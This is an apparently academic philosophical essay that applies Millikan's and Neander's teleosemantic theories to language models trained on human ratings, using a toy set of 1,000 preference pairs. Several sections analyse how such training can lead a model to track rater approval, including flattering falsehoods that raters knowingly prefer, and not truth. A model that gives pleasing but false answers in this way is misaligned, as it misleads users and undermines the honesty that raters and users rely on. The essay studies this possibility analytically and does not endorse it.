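An experiment with simulated raters supports this. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained models to predict people's ratings by combining the scores of several judges. The predictions remained reasonably good when 30 per cent of the simulated raters gave scores that varied at random by about three points. Systematic distortions harmed the predictions more.

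Raters can also deliberately choose answers they believe are false. In a third version of the example, the raters know that 100 of the false answers are false but prefer them because they are flattering. A state that tracks the raters' beliefs then predicts their choices no better than one that tracks truth, and only a state that tracks likely approval can predict every choice. The table gives the share of labels that each state matches and the lowest loss, in nats, that can be reached using that state alone.

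| What the state tracks | Misled raters | Random slips | Flattered raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 90%, 0.325 | 90%, 0.325 | 90%, 0.325 |
| Rater belief | 100%, near 0 | 90%, 0.325 | 90%, 0.325 |
| Likely approval | 100%, near 0 | 90%, 0.325 | 100%, near 0 |
| Confident tone | 80%, 0.500 | 74%, 0.573 | 80%, 0.500 |

The figures for truth are the same in all three versions. A developer who checked the labels against an encyclopaedia would find 10 per cent of them wrong, but that error rate would not show whether training had favoured tracking something other than truth.

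### Truth as a standard acquired in training

Some philosophers think that human feedback can make truth the standard for a model's states even though raters make mistakes. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether language models have beliefs. They grant that a model's states represent the world, but point out that representing something is not enough for believing it, because a belief is also supposed to be true. Someone who isn't the head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but would be mistaken to believe it.

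On their account, pretraining doesn't make truth a standard for a model's states. A pretrained model is supposed to fit its text, and an accurate picture of the world is at most a means of doing so. If a simpler, false picture fitted the text better, the model would be working correctly if it used that picture. Human feedback can reward truthfulness as well, so fine-tuning can select states for contributing to it. Truth is then part of the standard for those states, and they can be beliefs.

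Hofweber and colleagues concede that a state shaped by ratings may really be connected to what raters believe to be true. They leave this open, and note that a similar worry arises for a model with a camera and even for human perception, which may connect people only to how things appear. The comparison with perception helps them less than it seems to, because a frog misled by its eyes misses a meal, so selection works against such errors, whereas a false answer that misleads a rater is rewarded, and nothing later in training necessarily corrects this.

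In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams also defends the view that these states could be about truth. He applies Shea's test, on which what counts as success for a system depends on what stabilised its behaviour in the past. Williams argues that RLHF tends to remove false answers because they are false, so a model trained this way can have the task of giving true ones.

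He imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that, for a short while, few people hear about it. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds at predicting what people write but fails at naming the capital. The example separates truth from word statistics, and also from what raters believe. Raters who hadn't heard the news would prefer "Warsaw", and training on their choices would strengthen the false answer.

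Williams is still right that truth can play a causal role. In the 900 ordinary pairs, raters believed the true answer partly because it was true, since they had learned the fact or checked it. Truth still contributes to the rating, even though it does so through belief. Similarly, the heart's function is to pump, even though pumping keeps an animal alive by delivering oxygen. But the 900 pairs equally support the view that the state is about what raters believe, and the 100 pairs with misled raters support only that view.

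### When truth is a means to approval

A model could also track truth to predict approval. Williams describes a pretrained model continuing a text by someone who knows little geography. The model might first represent the correct capitals and then shift its answer away from them, because the most probable next word is a mistake.

The same arrangement would work for ratings. Suppose that one state tracks which answer is true, and another tracks whether raters usually get the question wrong. A later layer combines them, favouring the true answer to ordinary questions and the false answer to the rest. In the version with misled raters, the combination predicts all 1,000 choices. This requires the first state to be right in all 1,000 pairs, including the misled ones, because the model has to identify the false answer in order to favour it.

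In this mixed case, the combined output tracks approval, while an earlier state tracks truth and helps to secure the reward every time. Tracking truth can be the earlier state's function even though it is only a means to the reward, since most organs are also means to something else. For Hofweber and colleagues, though, a state that is useful only for predicting approval would not be a belief, however accurate it was. They would allow that it represents the capital but deny that it is supposed to be true. It is harder for a teleosemanticist to separate these two claims, because teleosemantics uses the same function to explain both what the state represents and when it is in error.

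Williams proposes an experiment to find out which correspondence a model relies on. Researchers would alter the model's activations to fit more closely either the real pairs of countries and capitals or pairs of words that often occur together, such as "Australia" and "Sydney". They would then compare how much each change improved the model's performance. For a pretrained model, performance would mean predicting probable words, and for a model trained on ratings, it would mean giving true answers. Judging the second model by true answers assumes that truth is the standard. Someone who thought the standard was approval would measure performance by ratings instead, and on the misled-rater pairs, truth and ratings would favour opposite answers.

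### Human beliefs and approval

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses teleosemantics to reach a different conclusion, that the states of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together. It holds that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, which people express both in text and in their annotations of a model's answers. It also argues that a system can have abilities relevant to the world, at least in the case of understanding, without states directed at the world, so it doesn't infer that models are incompetent.

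The misled-rater pairs fit this view, since raters' beliefs explain the choices that the truth doesn't. But "represents human beliefs" could mean two things. The state behind the answer "Sydney" might represent that raters think Sydney is Australia's capital, which is correct. Or it might represent that Sydney is the capital, which is the same mistake the raters make. Representing beliefs is an alternative to representing the truth only on the first reading. On the second, the state is about Australia, though it came to be so through the raters.

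The first reading also has to explain why the state represents what raters believe rather than what they approve of. If the reason is that belief is closer than truth to the change in the weights, approval is closer still, and the reward model's score is closer than approval. This is the distality problem again, this time downstream of the state. If the reason is that belief fits the labels better than truth does, approval fits them better than belief once some raters knowingly prefer a flattering falsehood.

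Shanahan (2022) gave an early statement of the approval view in *Talking About Large Language Models*. He imagines a politician, Boris Frump, whom half the public reveres and half reviles. Someone who asks a pretrained model to continue "Boris Frump is a" is asking which words are most likely to come next in human text. After RLHF, the question changes slightly to which words are most likely to come next among those that users and raters would most approve of. If the developers told raters to favour neutral answers, the model might continue with "well-known politician".

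This account describes what the whole model does, and Shanahan does not use it to assign contents to internal states. He also thinks the process that produced a model matters less than the finished product. He suggests that, in principle, an astronomical number of raters could start from random text and, over geological time, produce a model about as capable as one trained in the usual way. For a teleosemanticist, the two models' states could represent different things because their histories differ. Shanahan's description therefore can't establish that a state has the function of tracking approval. It could be right about the whole model even if some state in an earlier layer tracked which city is the capital.

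## Does Millikan's theory pick out truth?

Ruth Millikan chooses among a state's possible contents by asking what the world must be like if the mechanism that uses the state is to do its job. She set out this theory in the book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and developed it in the papers "Biosemantics" (1989) and "Speaking Up for Darwin" (1991). On this theory, the frog's state is about food. It is harder to complete a similar argument that a model's state is about truth, even though a conscientious rater is looking for a true answer.

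### Producers, consumers and mapping rules

On Millikan's theory, selection or learning has shaped a representation's producer and consumer to work together. The consumer responds to the representation in a way that is useful only if the world is a certain way. In a line Bergman quotes from "Biosemantics", Millikan says the producer must attend to "the language of its consumer".

Representations also come in families, with a rule that maps each member to a different condition. When a beaver slaps its tail, the place and time of the slap correspond to the place and time of the danger. Honeybees have a richer system, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as one of Millikan's favourite examples. The length and direction of one part of a returning bee's dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. If the direction of the dance changes, so does the place it represents.

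The rule covers new cases too. As Millikan notes in *Reading Mother Nature's Mind*, a person's digestive system is designed to digest french fries, although there was no separate selection for digesting them. Similarly, a rule established by training on some capital cities could extend to a capital that no rater judged.

To find the rule, Millikan looks at how the consumer performed its function on the past occasions that explain why it still exists. Millikan calls this the Normal way, with a capital N because it need not be the usual way. Most sperm never reach an egg, but the presence of an egg is still a Normal condition for a sperm to perform its function. Similarly, even if most tail slaps were false alarms, they would still be about danger, provided that beavers dive at the sound because some past dives saved beavers from predators.

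The 1984 book describes the explanation more exactly, in a passage Martínez quotes in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*. The explanation is a deduction that the mechanism succeeded, based on its structure, the conditions it was in when it performed its function, and natural laws. It should be the least detailed explanation that leaves no gaps, and the conditions should be "uniform over as large a number of historical cases as possible".

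### How the frog's state comes to be about food

Applied to the frog, the recipe goes like this:

1. The consumer is the machinery that aims and shoots the tongue.
2. Its function is to get food into the frog, because that effect of past tongue-flicks helped frogs to survive and so explains why frogs still have the machinery.
3. Only the flicks that fed a frog matter. Flicks that caught a pellet, or nothing, don't explain why the machinery lasted.
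4. On each successful occasion, there was something nourishing at the place where the tongue went. Without that fact, there is no explanation of how the flick fed the frog.
5. So the rule maps the state, occurring at a certain place and time, to frog food at that place and time, and this is the state's content.

The look of the prey plays no part in steps 2 to 4. A pale, motionless grub would have fed the frog just as well if the tongue had hit it. In "Speaking Up for Darwin", Millikan wrote that what matters to the systems using the frog's signals is "only whether they correspond to frog food".

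The same reasoning answers the distality problem. Light from the fly and an image on the retina help to produce the state, but neither can feed a frog. Millikan rules out both "little ambient black speck here now" and a shadow crossing the retina as the content, because neither has a direct causal role between the flick of the tongue and the next generation of frogs. The state represents the food out in the pond because the food does have that role.

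Millikan asks whether the cause of the frog's success was a fly, nutrition for a frog, or certain protein molecules, and concludes that no principle will settle how abstract the description should be. This vagueness seems tolerable in the frog's case, since the frog gets all three by swallowing the insect.

### Oxygen, crows and infertile hoverflies

Bergman argues that a condition can give a signal its content only if it differs for each signal in the family. This is a reply to the worry that Millikan's theory might make oxygen and normal gravity part of the content of a frog's signal for a fly, because every past success depended on them. Signals for prey on the left and prey on the right both require oxygen, but only the first requires food on the left. The reply works well for anything that stays the same whichever signal occurs.

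It doesn't help with conditions that vary from one snap to the next. An infected fly may kill the frog, and so may a nearby crow. Every snap that benefited a frog was at uninfected food with no crow about to strike, so the content should seemingly include all of these conditions. Neander made the same objection using male hoverflies, which chase females. A chase contributed to later generations only if the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs. But it seems wrong to say that a male misrepresents something when he chases a female that a bat will soon eat.

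Millikan replied in 2004 and 2009 by appealing to the producer of the state, here the male's visual system. That system can have the function of producing states that correspond to a condition only if it is sensitive to signs of that condition. The shadow a female casts on his retina contains no sign of her fertility or of any approaching bat.

Martínez thinks this reply fails, because a state can carry information about fertile females without distinguishing them from infertile ones. Suppose 1,000 things fly past a male hoverfly, of which 100 are female hoverflies, and 90 of those are fertile. His detector fires at all 100 females and at 20 other things. Any given thing that flies past has a 9 per cent chance of being a fertile female, but a thing that sets off the detector has a 75 per cent chance.

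Millikan uses a narrower test, limited to female hoverflies. A female hoverfly has a 90 per cent chance of being fertile, and the detector's firing doesn't raise that chance. Martínez objects that the result depends on which group one starts with. Among hoverflies of both sexes, or small flying things in general, the firing does make a fertile female more likely. According to Martínez, Millikan suggested in correspondence that the theory could allow "fertile female" as long as it went no further. Martínez believes it would go further, because fertile females usually survive long enough to reproduce, and there are stable reasons for this.

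The narrow test also threatens Millikan's own conclusion that the frog's state represents food. In the imagined record of 1,000 snaps at small, dark, moving things, 900 of the targets were edible. Once we know that something is small, dark and moving, the chance that it is food is 90 per cent. Learning that the frog's state occurred does not change that. So a test strict enough to remove fertility from the content of the hoverfly's state would also remove food from the content of the frog's.

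### The kimu

In 1992 the philosopher Paul Pietroski attacked the theory with a story about imaginary creatures, the kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state that red things cause. These mutants enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the kimu that climb avoid them.

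On Millikan's theory, the kimu's state represents the absence of snorf, because that is what made the climbing useful, although it is natural to say that the state represents red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag in the middle of a group of snorf, the kimu would eagerly run to it. A kimu might never have seen a snorf, and might not recognise one in front of it.

Millikan accepts that what a state represents can differ from what causes it. She asks how else a tortoise could think there is food in a certain direction, since nobody can see that something is nutritious. The philosopher Price adds that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red, although enjoying red seems to be reason enough.

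Millikan is right that a theory has to allow for the representation of things that aren't visible. But the tortoise is an easier case than the kimu, because a tortoise chews and digests its food, so other parts of it respond to food, whereas nothing in a kimu responds to snorf. In a 1989 defence of the theory's notion of function, Millikan said that the ultimate test of such a definition was its usefulness in building explanations. That test could support either reading of the kimu, since knowing what is red is more useful for predicting where a kimu will run this morning, but knowing where the snorf were is more useful for explaining why there are any hill-climbing kimu.

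### Applying the theory to the thousand pairs

The model resembles the kimu because one of its states might respond to one thing, such as a confident tone, and owe its influence to another. In the example of 1,000 preference pairs, raters always choose the answer they believe, which is true in 900 pairs and false in the other 100. We can treat the model's later layers as the consumer, since they make an answer more probable when the state is strong. Any function the ratings give these layers is to produce answers that raters prefer.

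The past successes are the pairs in which the state was stronger for the winning answer, since those pairs increased its influence. The table counts these pairs for three possible states. "True" and "believed" describe the answer for which the state was stronger.

| What the state tracks | Pairs that strengthened it | True | Believed | Pairs that weakened it | True | Believed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
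| Truth | 900 | 900 | 900 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Rater belief | 1,000 | 900 | 1,000 | 0 | – | – |
| Confident tone | 800 | 720 | 800 | 200 | 20 | 0 |

Because of how these imaginary raters choose, each state gained influence only when the rater believed the answer it favoured, and lost influence only when the rater didn't. The changes didn't always match whether the answer was true. The state that tracks truth lost influence in 100 pairs where it favoured a true answer, and the state that tracks belief gained influence in 100 pairs where it favoured a false one.

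Someone who thinks that the content is truth can treat the raters' competence as a background condition, like oxygen. Competent raters are needed whether the answer is "Canberra" or "Paris", but the city that has to be the capital changes with the answer. On this view, the background condition failed in the 100 misled-rater pairs. A state can still correctly pick out a true answer that an ignorant rater rejects, just as a frog can correctly detect a fly and then choke on it. The view also allows for false answers sometimes winning, because Millikan accepts that a consumer can achieve its usual result in an abnormal way.

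Another point for this defence is that truth helped bring about the 900 ordinary successes, but the fly's dark colour does nothing to nourish the frog once the tongue has hit it. Truth therefore has a better claim to be the content of the model's state than "small, dark, moving" has to be the content of the frog's.

But the raters' competence isn't much like oxygen, because it varies from question to question. "Canberra" wins only if the raters know that Canberra is the capital. Knowing this includes believing it, so the supposed background condition already contains the rival content.

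Millikan's theory also favours belief over truth. For the state that tracks belief, belief was present in all 1,000 successes and truth in only 900, so belief is the more uniform condition. For the state that tracks truth, both were present in all 900 successes, but belief is the more direct cause of the raters' choice. What a fly ate may explain why it is nourishing, but the frog's state isn't about the fly's last meal, because a fly that became nourishing in some other way would have done just as well. Likewise, an answer that raters believed for a bad reason was chosen just as surely as one they had looked up.

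If this is right, all three states have the same content, that raters believe the answer. The state that tracks tone is like the kimu's. It responds only to how the answer sounds, and it is mistaken in the 200 pairs where raters disbelieved the confident answer. The state that tracks truth is mistaken in 100 pairs, although it picks the right capital every time. This result is hard to accept, and it is one reason to want the producer to have a larger role in determining content.

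Under Millikan's narrow test, the content of the truth-tracking state should be truth, by the same reasoning she used about the hoverfly. Once we know that an answer is true, the chance that the raters believe it is 90 per cent, and learning that the state is strong doesn't change that chance. The state therefore carries no extra information about belief. The same test gives the belief-tracking state belief as its content and leaves the third state with only tone.

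These are the results most people would expect, but the narrow test would also stop the frog's state from being about food. A follower of Millikan who uses the test to argue that the model's state is about truth needs some other reason to say that the frog's state is about food. Without the narrow test, the frog's state is still about food, but even the model's most accurate state is about what raters believe.

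### Approval as the success itself

Even if the rater's belief is a better candidate than truth because it is closer to the rater's choice, approval isn't a better candidate than belief on Millikan's theory just because it is closer still. A Normal condition helps to explain how the consumer succeeded, so it can't be the success itself. It explains nothing to say that a tongue-flick helped a frog to reproduce because the frog reproduced, or that an answer won the rater's approval because the rater approved of it.

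Another reason to distinguish the state's content from the rater's approval is that a state can be correct even when the behaviour it guides fails, as when a frog detects a real fly and then chokes on it. If the state's content were that the rater will approve, the state would be correct whenever the later layers succeeded and incorrect whenever they failed.

This argument does exclude the rating and the other steps between the answer and the rating, just as the frog's state isn't about digestion. Whether it excludes the raters' belief depends on when they formed it. If they already thought that Sydney was the capital, the argument doesn't exclude their belief, because it was in place before the model answered, as the fly was before the frog snapped. But if a confident answer persuaded them, the argument does exclude their belief, because it was one of the answer's effects. The only relevant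 fact beforehand was that an answer of that kind would convince them.

Approval can return in the same way, as the property of being the kind of answer that raters would approve of. This property isn't the success itself, and it might help to explain the success. If being nourishing can be a Normal condition, it is hard to see why being likely to win approval can't. The explanation may seem empty, like that of Molière's doctor, who says opium sends people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power, but frog food is also defined by its effect, as whatever would nourish a frog that swallowed it.

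The better question is whether a more informative condition explains the raters' approval. In the version with misled raters, one does, because raters approve of whatever they believe, so knowing their beliefs tells us which answers they will choose. In the version with flattered raters, belief explains 900 of the choices and flattery explains the other 100, so the only condition that covers all 1,000 is that the answer was of a kind the raters would approve of. Similarly, "food" covers both flies and beetles, though they contain different nutrients.

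On Millikan's theory, a state can represent that an answer is likely to please raters, but not the approval that follows. The more varied the raters' motives are, the better "likely to please" fits the theory's criteria for content.

### Later layers or the person asking

A person also uses the model's output. Suppose a user asks for Australia's capital to send a letter to the parliament. The letter will arrive if the model answers "Canberra" but go to the wrong city if it answers "Sydney", whatever any rater believed. If the user is the consumer, the answer must be true for its use to succeed.

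Millikan's theory applies to communication of this kind. Jacob (2015), in *Millikan's Teleosemantics and Communicative Agency*, is particularly impressed that a single account covers both signals between mechanisms in one brain and the conventional signs of a public language. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* (2016) similarly holds that the behaviour of the monkeys that hear an alarm call determines the call's truth condition.

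However, the user sees only the model's sentence, which may get its meaning from a different history than the activations behind it. Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's outputs are meaningful because they depend on a language that already existed. On this view, they can be meaningful even if nothing inside the model has the kind of content that thoughts have. "Canberra is the capital" would then be about Canberra because of how people have used those words, whether or not a rater ever approved of the sentence.

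The sentence and the state that caused it to be selected could therefore be about different things. For example, a politician may tell a crowd that taxes will fall because the crowd wants to hear it. The sentence is about taxes, but the politician chose it because of a thought about the crowd.

Users' successes can affect the content of the internal state only if they help explain why training kept it, which requires users' experience to change the training data. If a rater only reads two answers and picks one, the rating is made before anyone has sent a letter. Developers could instead collect ratings after users had acted on the answers. By then, the people who had written to Sydney would have discovered their mistake, and many of the misled-rater pairs would disappear.

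The state might also have more than one consumer inside the model. Developers could train the same network both on people's ratings and on programming tasks scored only by whether the program runs correctly. Millikan imagines a sense organ under pressure to carry two slightly different kinds of information for two purposes, and says that its content would be equivocal. A state that served both kinds of training could similarly be equivocal between truth and rater belief.

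The case for truth is strongest when a model tracks truth in order to predict approval. The consumer of the truth-tracking state is then the later layer that reverses the state's true-or-false classification on questions that raters usually get wrong.

Suppose the state instead picked out the answer raters believe. On the 100 misled-rater pairs, the later layer would then favour the true answer over the believed one, and the raters would reject it, so the layer would succeed in only 900 pairs instead of all 1,000. The recipe that favoured belief for a simpler model therefore favours truth here, even though the state's role in those 100 pairs is to help make a false answer more probable.

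## Does Neander's theory pick out surface cues?

Karen Neander, unlike Millikan, holds that a state's content is determined by what the system producing it responds to. In the frog's case, that is something small, dark and moving. A language model's only input is text, which suggests that its states are about features of the text, such as a confident tone.

### The most specific function

Neander defended an early version of this view in the 1995 paper "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning". In one of its examples, the antelopes' altered haemoglobin has a chain of functions, from taking up more oxygen to helping the antelopes reach the richer pasture on higher ground. The haemoglobin performs each later function by performing the one before it.

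The links differ in what would count as a malfunction. If a drought ruins the high pasture, the antelopes go hungry, but their haemoglobin isn't malfunctioning, because it still takes up the extra oxygen. It would malfunction only if it failed to take up oxygen.

Neander proposed that this most specific link determines a state's content. The frog's visual system helps feed the frog by helping it catch things, and helps it catch things by detecting what is small, dark and moving. When the frog swallows a pellet, its visual system has still correctly detected something small, dark and moving, so the state was not mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Papineau used a similar rule in 1998 to explain why a desire for food is not a desire to absorb nutrients.

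However, the rule that makes the content the look of the prey rather than food also seems to make it the pattern of light on the retina. The visual system detects small, dark, moving things by responding to such patterns, so the pattern is an even more specific link. This is the distality problem again, and Neander's later theory adds a condition to deal with it.

### Response functions

Neander sketched the later theory in 2013 and developed it at length in *A Mark of the Mental* (2017). The theory rests on response functions. A system has a response function if selection favoured it for entering a certain state in response to a certain kind of cause. For example, the pupil has the function of narrowing in response to bright light.

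Millikan and others object that a function is something a trait does, whereas a state usually carries information about its causes. Neander replies that selection can favour a disposition to do one thing in response to another, so a function can involve causes as well as effects. The eye's pupil is an example, since it would be of little use if it narrowed at random rather than in response to bright light.

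On the later theory, a sensory state R represents C, and not some nearer cause of R, if it meets two conditions:

1. Selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C.
2. If selection also favoured the system for producing R in response to something nearer, that was because responding to the nearer thing was a means of responding to C, and not the other way round.

The second condition deals with the distality problem. A worm crawling past a toad reflects light onto the toad's retina, and selection favoured the toad's visual system for responding to both the worm and the light. But the toad responds to the light as a means of responding to the worm, not the other way round.

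This reverses the 1995 rule, which took the content to be the means. The content is now the end, but only from among the things that cause the state. This doesn't make food the content again because, on Neander's view, being nutritious doesn't cause the state.

### Toads and moving strips

Neander's main evidence comes from toads, which the neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert studied from the 1960s onwards. Ewert moved strips of cardboard past toads and counted how often the toads turned towards the strips. They treated a strip as prey when it moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but mostly ignored the same strip when it moved crosswise. Up to a point, they responded more strongly to longer strips moving lengthwise.

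T5(2) cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the toad's midbrain, show the same preference. They fire strongly when a strip moves lengthwise and weakly when it moves crosswise, and their firing usually leads to prey-catching. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier, 2018) describes the circuit that makes them selective. Signals from the retina reach the T5(2) cells through other cells in the tectum, which excite them, and through cells next to the thalamus, which inhibit them. The balance between excitation and inhibition produces the selectivity. An animal with a damaged thalamus will try to catch many unsuitable things, including an experimenter's hand and its own limbs.

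A worm crawling past is food, and it is also small, elongated and moving lengthwise. Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out the test that Neander uses to decide which of these properties does the causing. An event causes a state because it has property D, and not because it has property Q, if

1. the event causes the state;
2. it would have caused the state if it had had D but not Q; and
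3. it would not have caused the state if it had had Q but not D.

The cells fire when a cardboard strip moves lengthwise, because it looks like a worm even though it isn't food, and they don't fire at food that doesn't look like a moving worm. So a worm triggers the cells because of how it looks. Collier gives a natural example similar to the cardboard, the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida*. Toads find it distasteful, but it has the right shape and movement, so the cells fire and the toad tries to catch it.

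Selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no toad had, and ancestral toads' eyes weren't sensitive to nutritional value, so responding to it is not a function of the visual system. Neander concludes that the T5(2) state represents a configuration of visible features, namely something small and elongated moving in the direction of its length. By the same reasoning, the content doesn't specify whether a fly is infected or a crow is lurking, because no frog or toad could see that its prey was free of infection.

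Neander also argues that this content suits the science of vision. Mendelovici and Bourget (2019), in their review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, identify two principles behind her argument: a perceptual system must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents, and later processing must be able to extract visual content from the retina. A worm's shape and movement meet both requirements, but its food value meets neither.

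On this view, a healthy toad that snaps at cardboard has made no mistake about what is in front of it. The theory does allow for error, since a toad with a damaged thalamus misrepresents the experimenter's hand, although some philosophers worry that it allows too little.

### How far away is the content?

Neander's theory and Millikan's have opposite strengths. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that Millikan's theory settles how far away the represented thing is, because light on the retina doesn't feed an animal, but not which of the thing's properties the state represents. A dragonfly benefits from a mosquito being nutritious, small enough to catch and free of poison, and all three properties help explain the dragonfly's success. Neander's test is good at choosing between properties of a single object but has more trouble settling how far away that object is.

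Price and Artiga have questioned whether Neander's second condition is consistent with the theory's basic idea, that a state represents what normally causes it. Peter Schulte thinks it is consistent but gives the wrong contents in some cases. In his main example, which Garson describes in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, an insect turns red when it eats potassium, and toads snap at it only when it is red, because they need potassium. The potassium causes the redness, which causes the toad's state. Responding to red is then a means of responding to potassium, so by Neander's condition the toad represents a potassium-rich snack. Neander wanted the content to be a visible feature, and potassium is hidden from the toad.

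Schulte's revision replaces the second condition with a requirement about perceptual constancy, the ability to keep track of something while its effects on the senses vary. An object 1 centimetre tall covers 32 degrees of a toad's view when very close and 2 degrees when farther off, yet the T5(2) cells respond to it in both cases. The object is present every time, but no single retinal pattern is. To rule out a long list of retinal patterns joined by "or" as the content, Schulte adds that the content must be the most natural, or least disjunctive, of the state's normal causes. If several causes are equally natural, the content is the most immediate one, which makes the potassium-loving toad's state about red.

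Garson objects that the preference for natural causes is ad hoc, and that the potassium case isn't about distance, because the same insect is both red and rich in potassium. He prefers Dretske's solution, which relies on learning. A rat that already recognises rattlesnakes by sight and sound might learn to recognise them by smell, so the content couldn't be a fixed list of sensory patterns. Schulte has defended his own solution against this.

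Balthazar's objection is more fundamental, because it concerns how constancy works. Suppose a white surface reflects all the light that falls on it and a grey one reflects half. If 6 units of light fall on each, the eye receives 6 units from the white surface and 3 from the grey. In dimmer light it might receive 3 and 1.5. A visual system could keep seeing the first surface as white by treating the brightest region as white. But then two things stay the same when the lighting changes: the surface's colour and the location of the brightest region in the light reaching the eye. Both were present every time the system correctly saw white, and Schulte's requirement doesn't settle which one the system represents.

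The difference shows up when the lighting is uneven. If 3 units of light fall on the white surface and 9 on the grey, the eye receives 3 from the white and 4.5 from the grey, and the grey surface looks white. This is an error if the state represents the colour of the surface, but not if it represents the brightest region of the light.

Two further objections concern the requirement that a represented property must cause the state. Green argues that, under this requirement, seeing one object move through neighbouring places becomes seeing something at one place, then something at the next. Ganson points out that people judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but have no causal connection to it. Neander's defenders could relax the requirement, but they also need it to exclude food from what the toad's state represents.

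### What a language model responds to

Text is a model's only connection with the world. Goldstein and Levinstein think models represent the world, but they also present the sceptic's case that a model has never seen a rainbow or handled a hammer, and that its training puts no direct pressure on it to represent the truth. On Neander's theory, a state can be about only what its producer responds to, so it matters a great deal that a model is connected with the world only through text.

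In the example of 1,000 preference pairs, one possible state was stronger for the more confident answer in every pair, including the 260 in which that answer was false, so it responds to confident tone rather than truth. Ratings strengthened this response because raters preferred the confident answer in 800 pairs, much as selection strengthened the toad's response to wormlike things because enough of them were nourishing. On Neander's theory, the state is therefore about confident tone and was correct in all 1,000 pairs, whereas on Millikan's theory it was mistaken in 200 of them.

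The state could still be mistaken, for example if researchers switched it on by editing the activations during a hesitant answer, or if a meaningless string of characters happened to trigger it. But it would not be mistaken when it responded to a confident falsehood.

Neander's theory rules out the view that the tone-tracking state represents truth and that confident writing regularly makes it misrepresent. Mendelovici and Bourget object that the theory leaves no room for reliable misrepresentation, in which a system that is working properly represents one thing although something else reliably causes the state. They suggest that colour experience may be an example, since it arguably presents colours as simple properties when its causes are complicated patterns of reflectance. Even if they are right about colour, Neander's theory seems right about the tone-tracking state. That state matched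 what raters believed in 800 pairs and the truth in only 740, so its history gives no special reason to connect it with truth.

The state that tracks truth is harder to classify. It was stronger for the true answer in all 1,000 pairs, even when the false answer sounded more confident, so it doesn't respond to tone. By Neander's test, though, it doesn't respond to truth either. If Australia moved its capital to Sydney tonight, a model with the same weights, reading the same text, would go into the same states as before. The state would still be stronger for "Canberra" than for "Sydney", even though "Sydney" would now be the true answer.

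The state responds to a pattern in the text, in which "Canberra" follows a question about Australia's capital, "Paris" follows one about France's, and so on. This pattern is not a surface cue, since it picks out the true answers. Neander's theory seems to limit the state's content to features of text, but those features need not be stylistic.

The state that tracks rater belief responds to a slightly different set of pairings, in which "Sydney" follows the question about Australia. The three states therefore have different contents, which is an advantage over Millikan's theory. Without her narrow test, that theory gave all three the same content.

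However, the list of pairings is long, and it is hard to say what "Canberra" and "Paris" have in common except that both answers are true. Schulte's preference for natural contents could favour truth for this reason, but only if the facts are among the state's normal causes, because he applies the preference only to those causes.

### Can the content reach back to the facts?

The fact that Canberra is the capital helps explain, through the pretraining text, why the model has the state. Neander's second condition allows the toad's state to represent the worm rather than the light, so it might also seem to allow the model's state to represent Canberra rather than the text.

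The toad's state and the model's differ because a response function involves triggering causes. Balthazar illustrates the term with Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Turning the key is the triggering cause of a car's starting, while the way the engine was designed and assembled is a structuring cause. A worm triggers the toad's state each time. The fact that Canberra is the capital is a structuring cause of the model's state, since it helped to shape the weights. Someone's question, together with the words of the answer, triggers the state, and people would ask the same question whichever city was the capital. The means-to-end condition can't make the state represent that fact, because it applies only to things that already meet the first condition.

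Some facts do cause the text a model receives. A car's battery is flat, so its driver types that the car won't start and the headlights are dim. A model that searches the web may read a page that names Canberra as Australia's capital, which the page's author wrote because it is true. In these cases the fact causes the text, as the worm causes the pattern of light that reaches the toad's eye.

Even then, whether the flat battery or the driver's description counts as the end depends on what selection rewarded. Toads got food by responding to light only when a worm had reflected it, so responding to the light helped them only as a means of responding to worms. But a rater who reads the driver's message and two replies will prefer the reply that suits the description, even if the driver has misdescribed the problem and the battery is fine. Responding to the description is therefore rewarded even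 when it isn't a means of responding to a flat battery. If drivers rated the replies after trying them, replies based on wrong descriptions would get low ratings, and the flat battery would be a better candidate for the end. The means-to-end condition therefore depends on what benefits the system, which is where Millikan's theory starts.

Schulte's appeal to constancy could extend a state's content beyond the text, but only to what the user is asking, not to the answer. People ask for Australia's capital in many wordings and languages. If the same state occurs for all of them, no particular string of tokens is its normal cause. A user's wish to know the capital triggers all these prompts. Balthazar's objection also applies, since the prompts share a complicated property of the text too, that of being one way of wording the question.

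### Beyond perception

Neander offers the theory only for sensory-perceptual states, so Millikan's point that tomorrow has never caused a thought about tomorrow is no objection to it. Because of this restriction, though, anyone who applies the theory to a language model has to extend it.

Neander's theory extends fairly easily to some of a language model's states. The model's input is text, and states that detect bold type or a confident phrase do a job like that of the T5(2) cells. Mendelovici and Bourget's main worry is that Neander's arguments suit the unconscious states described by cognitive scientists better than everyday experiences such as tasting coffee. This matters less for language models, because we can ask what their states represent without assuming that they have experiences.

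A state that tracks which city is the capital is more like a memory. For the state to be about the city, the theory would have to explain how a fact that shaped a system can become content without triggering anything. If the theory simply counted structuring causes as content, it would include too much, because popular mistakes about Australia also shaped the weights.

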